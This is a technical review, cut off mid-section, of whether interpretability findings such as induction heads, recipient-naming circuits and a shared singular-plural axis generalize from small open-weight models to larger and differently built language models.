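# Generalizing Mechanistic Findings from Small Open Models to Frontier Language Models

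## What it means for a finding to carry over to another model

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks, while other kinds of evaluation compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers record a model's internal activity, alter it, and try to work out what each part of the network does. They mostly study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text by predicting it one piece at a time.

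Mechanistic research requires access to a model's internals, which few people have for frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Most of these are closed, so outsiders can only give them inputs and see their outputs. Outside researchers therefore study open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. They favor small ones because the analysis takes a lot of computation. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports that most direct work of this kind uses models with around 8 billion parameters or fewer.

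Suppose a team maps a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task, such as finishing the sentence "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. The team finds the components that pick out "Mary" and shows that the model fails without them. A reader then concludes that language models name recipients in this way. That conclusion extends evidence from one model to thousands, including some whose internals nobody outside the company that built them has examined. Whether it follows depends on how similar separately trained networks become, and on what counts as the same circuit in two different networks.

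### Why look inside at all

A capacity claim is a claim that a model can do something in a particular way, such as adding numbers by a general procedure rather than just recalling sums from its training text. Behavioral tests have trouble establishing how the model does it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, compare a model that holds a lookup table of memorized sums with one that has learned an algorithm for addition. They argue that only the second is competent at addition, even if its algorithm looks nothing like the human one. Yet the two models get the same score on any test whose sums all appear in the table. Testers can add longer or more unusual sums, but this rules out only the shortcuts they have thought of. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) treats this as a general problem of underdetermination, in which very different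 systems can produce the same outputs, so outputs alone cannot settle which competence produced them.

Examining a model's internals can show how it produced an answer. It can also show that a model has an ability despite failing a test for it. Millière and Rathkopf describe small transformers that had already formed a general circuit for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) while leftover memorized answers still kept their test scores low. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an analysis may identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior.

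### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates in turn. GPT-2 small has 12 layers.

The running list for a token is its residual stream. Layers add to the list and do not replace it. In a model with two layers, leaving aside a rescaling step, the final list for a token is

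h₂ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂)

where h₀ is the list at the start, A₁ and A₂ are what the attention heads of each layer add, and M₁ and M₂ are what the neurons add. This additive form matters a great deal in practice, since it lets a researcher take a prediction apart into the contributions of single components.

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights, which sum to one, over that token and the ones before it. It then adds a mixture of information from those positions, weighted accordingly, to the token's list of numbers. In "Mary lost her keys", a head might put most of its weight for "her" on "Mary", so that the list for "her" includes information about who the owner is. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all.

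Neurons work on one token at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and, when the result is high enough, adds its own pattern to the stream. A neuron might become active only on the word "blue", but many have no single clear meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image-recognition networks, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore also look for features, internal patterns that stand for something identifiable, in combinations of neurons. Such a combination is a direction, a line in the space of possible activity along which one property varies.

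### Methods for studying them

Six methods recur throughout this literature.

- Probing: the researcher trains a simple classifier to read a property off the model's internal activity, for example whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Success shows that the information is there. It does not show that the model uses it.
- Ablation: the researcher removes or neutralizes a component and looks at what the model can no longer do. If the model stops naming "Mary" once a certain head is off, that head contributes to the task.
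- Activation patching: the researcher copies activity from one run of the model into another. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one layer's activity from the first run into the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, the copied activity carried the information about the city.
- Steering: the researcher adds a direction to the model's activity to change its behavior. Adding a direction that separates warm reviews from hostile ones may make the model's own reviews warmer.
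- Sparse autoencoders: a second network learns to rebuild the model's activity h from a large stock of features, few of them active at once. Its training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt activity, z lists the strengths of the features, and λ sets the penalty for using many of them. One feature might be active only on legal language.
- Transcoders: a second network learns to imitate a layer's neurons, producing their output from their input by way of sparse features. In a cross-layer transcoder a feature can add to several later layers, which helps in tracing, say, how a "Texas" feature early in the model leads to an "Austin" feature later on.

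Probing yields only correlations, as do sparse autoencoders unless researchers change the features and measure the effect on the model's output. Interventions such as ablation, patching and steering can support causal claims, but only about the model under study. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model on a task may fail in another.

### The universality hypothesis

The hope that findings will carry over is called universality. Olah and colleagues made it the third of three claims about neural networks that they labeled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in several image networks with different designs, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They called this evidence anecdotal and noted that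 it could mislead, since a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures and still be different features.

*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020) suggested that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and look for the same entries in every network. If it mostly failed, they would have to pick a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the universality claim to language models by reporting attention heads with the same behavior and similar internal workings in different transformers.

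Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the hypothesis in two. Strong universality claims that the same features and circuits arise in all models that people train in similar ways. Weak universality claims only that common principles underlie them, which each model puts into practice with somewhat arbitrary parts. To tell these apart they trained small networks on tasks whose solutions they could work out completely. The easiest to picture is addition on a clock with 113 hours. A network can represent the number a as a rotation by the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k. Turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the angle for a + b. The network then scores each possible answer c by

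cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is the right answer. Any k from 1 to 56 will do, and a network can use several at once.

Clock addition is one case of a more general recipe, which also covers other mathematical operations such as combining permutations. Chughtai and colleagues examined networks for seven such operations, in two architectures, with four seeds (random starting points for training) each. All the networks followed the recipe, but the choice and number of representations, the counterparts of k, varied from seed to seed even when the architecture and data were the same. Chughtai and colleagues took this as good evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. However, their tasks have exact answers and a known set of possible solutions, and they did not test whether the result extends to larger models doing practical work.

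The weak form is also less definite than it sounds, because it depends on how abstractly one describes an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later researchers found qualitatively different circuits for clock addition under different training settings, and sometimes more than one in a single network. Two such networks may match if both are described as "rotates by angles and compares" but differ if they are described step by step. According to the same paper, writers use "universality" for shared features, shared circuits and shared algorithms, and rarely separate them.

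In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues find that attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models and scales, which supports weak universality. They find less support for strong universality. The evidence for it comes mostly from measures of overall similarity between networks' representations, and recent work has shown those results to be fragile. Some researchers expect models to become more alike as they grow and train on more data. Even if they are right, this applies mainly to comparisons between large models, and a small model could still differ from them.

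### What a model instance is

A claim about "language models" covers a whole population, but any experiment samples only a few of its members. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, calls each member a model instance and defines it by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. Changing any of these produces a different instance, so a circuit found in one instance may or may not be present in another.

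Models that differ only in their random seed vary the least. Models can also differ in scale, architecture and training regime. Pythia, a family of open-weight models that EleutherAI built for experiments of this sort, repeats nearly the same design at many sizes on the same data. Trott counts size as part of architecture, but it is useful to separate them because a developer can enlarge a model without otherwise changing its design. Architecture covers the rest of the design. For example, Llama 3 uses a different form of attention from GPT-2's, and DeepSeek-V3 divides its neurons into blocks and sends each token through only some of them. Training regime covers the data and everything done with it, including fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

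GPT-2 small differs from a current frontier model on all three axes. If a circuit appears in only one of them, comparing the two can't show which difference is responsible. Families like Pythia help because they hold most things constant, but such families are rare. Trott concedes that the models available for study are not a representative sample of possible models, since developers build them for particular research or commercial purposes.

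### When two circuits count as the same

Trott's plainer account of the same work, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives the example of a researcher who studies Pythia-14m, a model with six layers of four heads each. The researcher finds two heads that tie "quick" and "brown" to "fox" and "lazy" to "dog", and reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. If someone retrains the model from another seed, there is no reason to expect the heads in those positions to do the same job.

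Except in a few modified architectures, a head's number within its layer is an arbitrary label, so "layer 4, head 2" cannot generalize to another model. Each layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream, and the order of addition makes no difference. Swapping heads 2 and 4, along with their parameters, would leave the model's computation unchanged. The layer's number does mean something, because later layers work on what earlier ones have added.

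Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in different models could correspond. He borrows the approach from neuroscience, where no two brains match cell for cell and researchers compare cells by function, connections or development.

Functional correspondence means that components in two models do the same job, wherever they are in each model. In the hypothetical example, researchers would disable the noun-phrase heads in both models and check that neither can still match adjectives to their nouns. Trott regards this as the minimum, and probably the only kind of correspondence that is strictly necessary. The other kinds add detail and confidence.

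Developmental correspondence means that similar components form at similar points in training. For example, two models might both form their noun-phrase heads after about 2 billion tokens. Positional correspondence means that the components sit in similar places, measured by either absolute layer or relative depth. A head in layer 3 of 6 and a head in layer 12 of 24 are in different layers but at the same relative depth. When Trott measured one very simple type of head across sizes and seeds of Pythia, the heads formed at similar points in training, but their positions varied much more.

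A relational match depends on how a component connects to others. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. One head marks each token with the token before it, and a second head, in a later layer, uses that mark. Finding the same pair in the same arrangement in another model is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than finding either head alone. Configurational correspondence, the least explored of the five, concerns geometry, such as whether heads with the same function occupy the same region of parameter space. The clock networks suggest a version of it for internal activity, in which two networks share a configuration if both arrange the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, whichever neurons they use.

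Trott argues that two circuits with the same function can still differ in informative ways, for instance by forming at different times, and that such differences may be traceable to differences between the models. Function is itself hard to pin down, because researchers always identify a circuit from a particular set of prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote several variants of the same task, such as a version of the recipient task with three people instead of two, then located a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others within the same model. In 86 of the 136 pairs of variants, the circuit for one variant explained the model's behavior on the other, but not the reverse. Two teams that study different models with slightly different prompts could therefore report different circuits even if the models work in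 the same way.

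## Induction heads: a copying mechanism found in models of many sizes

Induction heads, the second half of the induction circuit, make a model more likely to predict token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. Researchers first described them in transformers with two layers and later found them in models with billions of parameters. Trott considers them a promising candidate for a mechanism that generalizes across models.

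### The two steps

Suppose a story mentions "the Dursleys" several times, and the model splits the name into the tokens "Durs" and "leys".

1. At the first "leys", a previous-token head attends to the token just before it. The head adds to the list of numbers for "leys" the information that "Durs" came before it.
2. When "Durs" appears again, an induction head in a later layer compares it with the marks on all earlier tokens. The mark on "leys" matches, so the head attends to "leys" and copies it, which raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

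An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this, because the induction head depends on information that an earlier layer has written. The rule works for any A and B, so it does not rely on memorized word pairs.

Researchers can therefore test for it with random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give a model 50 random tokens r₁ … r₅₀ and then the same 50 again, r′₁ … r′₅₀. They score head a by

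S(a) = Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the attention that the head gives, from a token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. After they divide by the head's total attention, the score lies between 0 and 1.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes evidence of a different circuit in GPT-2 that produces the same behavior. An earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their position in the text. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This works only in models that, like GPT-2, add position information to the residual stream. In the terms of the previous section, the two circuits correspond in function but not in how their parts relate.

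### Anthropic's evidence from 34 models

In that 2022 paper, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic made a much larger claim, that induction heads might produce most of the in-context learning in large transformers. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts text better when more text comes before it, and measured it as the difference in loss, or prediction error, between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage.

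Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, with one training run for each. Some had one to six layers and only attention heads, and others of the same depths also had neurons. Six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In the models with more than one layer, in-context learning jumped early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. In-context learning, measured as a difference in loss, rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads or showed the jump.

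Changes that happen together may have a common cause, so the team also intervened on the models. They altered the architecture so that a head could match on a blend of a token and its predecessor, which lets a single layer do both steps. With this change, a one-layer model did make the jump, and a two-layer model made it earlier. The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing heads from trained small models. In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

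They had no ablations for the full-scale models, and they graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They supply some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They supply most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

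For large models, the evidence was 14 or 15 snapshots per training run and the similarity of their curves to those of small models. The paper advises caution about extrapolating over many orders of magnitude and offers another explanation, that the jump might mark the point at which a model first combines heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results of combining heads, and larger models have the capacity for more of the others.

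Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One that copied random sequences also translated, attending from a French or German sentence to the English word whose translation should come next. Another attended mostly to earlier lines of the same category in a list of labeled word pairs such as "June grape: 1". These examples make a wider role for induction heads plausible but don't show how large that role is.

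The team also found that their measure was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model predicted better at every position. Most of the larger models' advantage arose within the first ten tokens, before the measure starts.

### When and where the first head forms

The heads that Trott measured in Pythia belong to the first half of the circuit: they attend to the preceding token. He tested nine seeds each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) at 16 checkpoints during training, using sentences from ten English stories. For a head h and a sentence of n tokens, the score is

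R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A_h(i, i − 1)

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head gives, from token i, to the token just before. A head that scores 0.8 puts 80% of its attention there on average.

In all four model sizes, strong scores appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Trott pooled all seeds and sizes and fitted one curve to each model's highest score at each step. Training time alone accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores (R² = 0.95). In larger models, scores began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

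The agreement on timing may be partly due to how similar these models are. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the input length. The Pythia models were all trained on passages of the same length, but if this result carries over to full language models, the timing should differ in models trained on longer passages.

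In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest induction heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, they showed only a weak tendency to form in the middle layers.

As Trott notes, these scores describe where heads attend, but establishing what the heads do would take a causal test. Olsson and colleagues had already found that, in their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended exactly as induction heads do but lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

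### Models without attention heads

Pythia models with different seeds and sizes differ from each other far less than a transformer differs from Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model, in which each layer keeps a fixed-size summary, the state, and updates it token by token. It has no attention heads to retrieve information from earlier tokens. Each layer also contains a short convolution, which blends a token with the few before it.

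Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced induction in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. They changed B to another token and patched activity along one path at a time to see which paths mattered. Most of the effect ran through the state in layer 17. The convolution merged A and B and wrote the pair into the state one token late, at the token after B. When A appeared again, the model retrieved B from the state. They call the delay "off by one" and do not know why it arises. They conclude that Mamba and Transformers use the same algorithm, though their comparison of the circuits is qualitative.

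They trained sparse autoencoders on this Mamba and on Pythia-160M, which has the same training data, and looked for the Mamba feature that best matched each Pythia feature. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between Pythia and another Pythia trained from a different seed, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation little more than changing the seed did. But the closest matches were mostly simple features that are active on single tokens. More abstract features matched less well, both between architectures and between seeds.

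Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models from scratch on a recall task. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model should answer 3. They corrupted the key (here the first C), then restored the original activity at one position at a time to find where the link between C and 3 was stored. In transformers, restoring activity at the 3 repaired the answer, as expected from an induction circuit. In Mamba it did not, because a single layer performed the whole task. Mamba was nearly as accurate as the transformers, giving the right answer a probability of up to 90%, compared with 100%.

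Whether Mamba performs induction then depends on the definition. Arora and colleagues examined that single layer and found that the convolution usually moved the key's information to the token after the value, the same delay that Wang, Ge and colleagues had seen. Arora and colleagues count this as induction because the model first links the pair and then retrieves it, but it is still a different circuit at the level of layers and positions.

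Pretrained models gave a different result. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, compared transformer, Mamba and hybrid models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All of them used a small number of heads to retrieve information from the prompt in two steps. One head condenses each segment of text into its last token, and another combines the condensed segments. (A Mamba layer has units that act as heads.) In the hybrid, which adds a few attention layers to a state-space model, the attention layers performed the second step. Bick and colleagues attribute the conflict with the results of Arora's team to the setup, since models of at most three layers on artificial tasks may learn mechanisms that pretrained language models do not. The comparison is complicated by one of the state-space models Bick's team tested, which had been trained to imitate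 a Llama transformer and may have learned its method from that model.

### What induction heads explain in larger models

In-context learning also commonly refers to few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", it answers "Rome". Few-shot learning depends on a different kind of attention head.

Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "name the capital". To find them, researchers first record a head's average output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer reveal the task, and insert that average into the model as it processes the shuffled prompt. The head's score is

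f(shuffled prompt, average inserted)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y]

where f(…)[y] is the model's score for the right answer y. A high value means that this one head can restore much of the missing task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 open-weight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads of each kind. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. Function-vector heads still had fairly high induction scores, so ablating the top induction heads can also remove heads that carry information about the task.

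They therefore ablated each kind of head while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between their effects widened with model size. Induction heads were still present in the larger models, with similar induction scores at every size.

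On Anthropic's measure, by contrast, removing induction heads from models above 345 million parameters affected the difference in loss more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with earlier work mainly to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues had good evidence about one kind of in-context learning in small models, but it does not transfer to few-shot learning in larger ones.

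Induction heads and function-vector heads may be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had scored as induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suspect that learning induction helps models develop function-vector heads, but did not test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

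The balance also depends on factors other than size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the ablations on models that gain layers during training and on models that run some layers more than once. Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot learning, but when larger shares of heads were removed, these models depended more on induction heads than an ordinary transformer did.

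The role of function-vector heads also has limits. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*) looked for them in six models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Adding the heads' average outputs to prompts without examples improved answers in transformers and Mamba, but barely in Mamba2, its successor. In two hybrids, the effect came mostly from the attention layers. The effect was strong for tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming capitals, and weak for tasks that require understanding a passage, such as classifying hate speech. All the models learned from examples in broadly similar ways despite these internal differences.

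Ablation becomes harder to interpret as models grow, because other heads can make up for a missing one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models, then measured how much better each model still predicted a block of random tokens the second time it appeared. This advantage shrank by between 3.6% and 63.7%, with the two smallest drops in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed every induction head it had identified. On an artificial sequence task, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance.

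Redundancy might also partly explain why Yin and Steinhardt found a small effect from removing induction heads, since other heads could have taken over. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, because they removed up to 20% of all heads and few-shot accuracy held up only when the function-vector heads remained.

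## Sentence tasks: naming the recipient and matching verb to subject

Researchers have also traced circuits for two tasks closer to ordinary writing than repeated random tokens. In indirect object identification, the model names the person who receives something. In subject-verb agreement, it picks a verb that matches its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". Small models can do both, so researchers can study these tasks in models ranging from GPT-2 small to those with tens of billions of parameters.

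### The recipient circuit in GPT-2 small

The sentence "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" should end with "Mary". Researchers measure how strongly a model prefers that answer by the difference between two logits, the raw scores that it gives to possible next tokens:

logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive difference means the model favors "Mary". A difference of 2 makes "Mary" about seven times (e²) as likely as "John". Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the right answer, so the two versions make a good pair for activation patching.

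Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out GPT-2 small's circuit for this task in 2022. Its 26 attention heads carry out three main steps.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads register that this name has already appeared.
2. At the final token, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this information and steer later heads away from John.
3. Name-mover heads, also at the final token, attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

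In effect, the circuit finds the name that occurs twice and gives the other one. It also has backup name movers, which take over when a researcher disables the main ones, and some heads that lower the right answer's score.

### The same steps in Pythia, with different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such a circuit survives further training and a change in model size. The team studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at snapshots spread over 300 billion tokens of training. At each snapshot, they used an automated method to score every connection between components, then kept the smallest set of connections that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

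All but the smallest model learned the recipient task. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance. But the heads that acted as name movers changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady.

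To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, the team measured how much of each step ran through the expected kind of head:

share = (effect of ablating the expected heads) / (effect of ablating everything that could act at that step)

For instance, they compared the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers' input with that of all earlier heads. Name movers and copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of names that have already appeared, accounted for more than 70% of the final step. The other shares were mostly above 50%. None of the shares shifted sharply when heads swapped roles, and they were also high in the larger models.

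The circuits did not match completely across models. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, but the larger models' circuits did. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads hurt performance because they suppress the correct name. In Pythia, they help because they suppress "John", the more frequent name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits (a correlation of 0.72 for both sentence tasks).

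In Trott's terms, these circuits correspond in function and in how their parts relate, but not in position. The evidence is limited because Tigges and colleagues searched each snapshot for heads that fit the known algorithm. With a share of 50%, there may be other routes that they did not describe. The Pythia models also have the same basic design and training data, and the team warns that harder tasks allow more varied solutions.

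### How many heads a circuit needs

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Venkatesh tested them on the recipient task, an induction test with random tokens, and recall of simple facts such as the capital of France, then removed heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage.

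| Model | Recipient task | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual-recall counts are for facts that all the models in a family could recall. The paper gives two counts for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, one and eight. Pythia-160M failed the induction test from the start, so its entry does not describe a working circuit.

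Venkatesh attributes the gap between the families to grouped-query attention. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token, a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far to get its attention weights, and then mixes their values in those proportions. In Pythia each head computes all three in its own way. In Qwen2.5 several heads share keys and values, which saves memory when the model writes text:

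output of head i = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d) V_g

Qᵢ holds the head's own queries, K_g and V_g are the keys and values of its group g, d is the dimension of a query, and softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

Because of this design, disabling one shared set in Qwen2.5 disrupts every head in the group, whereas one ablation in Pythia disables a single head. The lower counts may therefore come from disrupting more heads at a time as well as from a more concentrated circuit.

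The location of the critical head is also a reason for caution. For the recipient task, it was in the last of 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B but in the first layer in the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. A head in the first layer feeds everything after it, and in both larger models the first layer was also critical for factual recall. Removing the head may therefore disrupt the model's processing in general rather than a circuit for recipients. Venkatesh found that removing a randomly chosen head from a middle layer did no harm, but that control does not test this possibility.

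Venkatesh concludes that architecture is a better predictor than size of how concentrated a circuit is, and suggests that large deployed models, most of which share keys and values in some way, may be easier to analyze than people assume. But Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training recipe. As Venkatesh acknowledges, isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without key-value sharing. Still, a count from one family can be far off for another of similar size, as the induction count was 22 in Pythia-1.4B and 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

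### Comparing subspaces

If attention heads change function during training and group differently across model families, they may be the wrong thing to compare. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, instead compared subspaces, which are small sets of directions in a model's activity, regardless of which heads or neurons write to them. Schiffman calls a subspace an algorithmic core if a task depends on it and it recurs in separately trained models. The method has four steps.

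1. Run the model on many prompts and record its activity at one layer. After subtracting the average, put the results in a matrix H with one row per prompt.
2. For each prompt, compute how much the task's output would change if each number in that activity changed slightly. Collect these sensitivities in a matrix J.
3. Decompose the product of the two, HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ. Directions get a large value in Σ if the activity varies along them and the output responds to them.
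4. Keep the r strongest directions and map them back into the model's activity. The core is the span of HᵀU_r.

Steps 1 and 2 both matter because activity can vary in ways that don't affect the output, and the output can be sensitive to directions in which the activity never varies.

Schiffman then tested the core by intervention. If h is the activity and P the projection onto the core, then Ph keeps only the core and h − Ph removes it. A core is sufficient if the model still performs the task with Ph, and necessary if performance falls to about chance with h − Ph. In the language models, Schiffman made these changes relative to the average activity μ and added a third test, which flips the core:

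h′ = h − 2P(h − μ)

If the core controls the answer, flipping it should reverse the answer.

A toy problem shows what it means for two models to share a core. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict a sequence of four symbols arranged in a ring. At each step the sequence repeats its symbol with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common. But in each network, 3 of the 64 dimensions were enough to keep the full accuracy of 0.748, and removing those 3 cut accuracy to chance, about 0.25.

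The three cores lay in almost entirely different directions. Their overlap was 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical, about what two random three-dimensional subspaces would have (3/64, or roughly 0.05). Yet when Schiffman found the best-matching combinations of directions between two networks, the activity in their cores correlated at about 0.99 on average. The networks held the same information in different coordinates.

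High correlations of this kind are easy to get. In a larger set of 12 networks, randomly chosen three-dimensional subspaces reached 0.89 on the best-matching combination and 0.65 on the second. Only the third clearly separated random subspaces, at 0.16, from cores, at 0.95. The core's dynamics provide better evidence. Schiffman fitted a linear rule that takes the core's state at one symbol to its state at the next. The rule's eigenvalues were 0.75 ± 0.25i and about 0.5, matching those of the process that generated the sequence.

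### One axis for singular and plural

Schiffman next applied the method to subject-verb agreement in six open-weight models from four families. The prompts put a second noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, as in "The key to the cabinets". The output measure was

f = (logit(are) + logit(were)) − (logit(is) + logit(was))

In every model, the core reduced to a single axis. The table gives the probability that a plural prompt scores higher on f than a singular one in a given model, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal.

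| Model | Parameters | Layer of the axis | Intact model | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
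| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

In one example, "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75 and lowered that of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01. Schiffman also flipped the axis while the models wrote freely, at points where one of the four verbs was likely. GPT-2 medium then produced "all men is created equal". Errors also appeared in verbs outside the original four, such as "has" and "have", which suggests that the axis represents grammatical number in general.

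Removing the axis pushed the scores well below chance. The nearer noun always had the opposite number from the subject, so the models most likely still had information about that noun and matched the verb to it instead. This would also explain why all six models did better than normal when only the axis was left.

Schiffman gave each model the same prompts and correlated the prompts' positions along the axis between models. Correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 in comparisons that involved another family. Any two models that get the verb right will agree to some extent, because singular prompts fall on one side and plural ones on the other. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of both nouns' number, so the models also agreed on finer differences between prompts.

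The axis is near the end of each network, and at the final layer in GPT-2 large and Gemma-2. By that point the model has largely determined which verb to use. A shared axis there is good evidence that the models arrive at the same quantity, but little evidence of how they identify which noun is the subject.

### Two linked cores for the recipient task

The recipient task shows intermediate steps more clearly. Schiffman first looked for a core at the final token alone and found that it had 7 to 21 dimensions, depending on the model. Flipping this core reversed the answer, but removing it left performance largely intact, so the information must also have been present elsewhere in the models.

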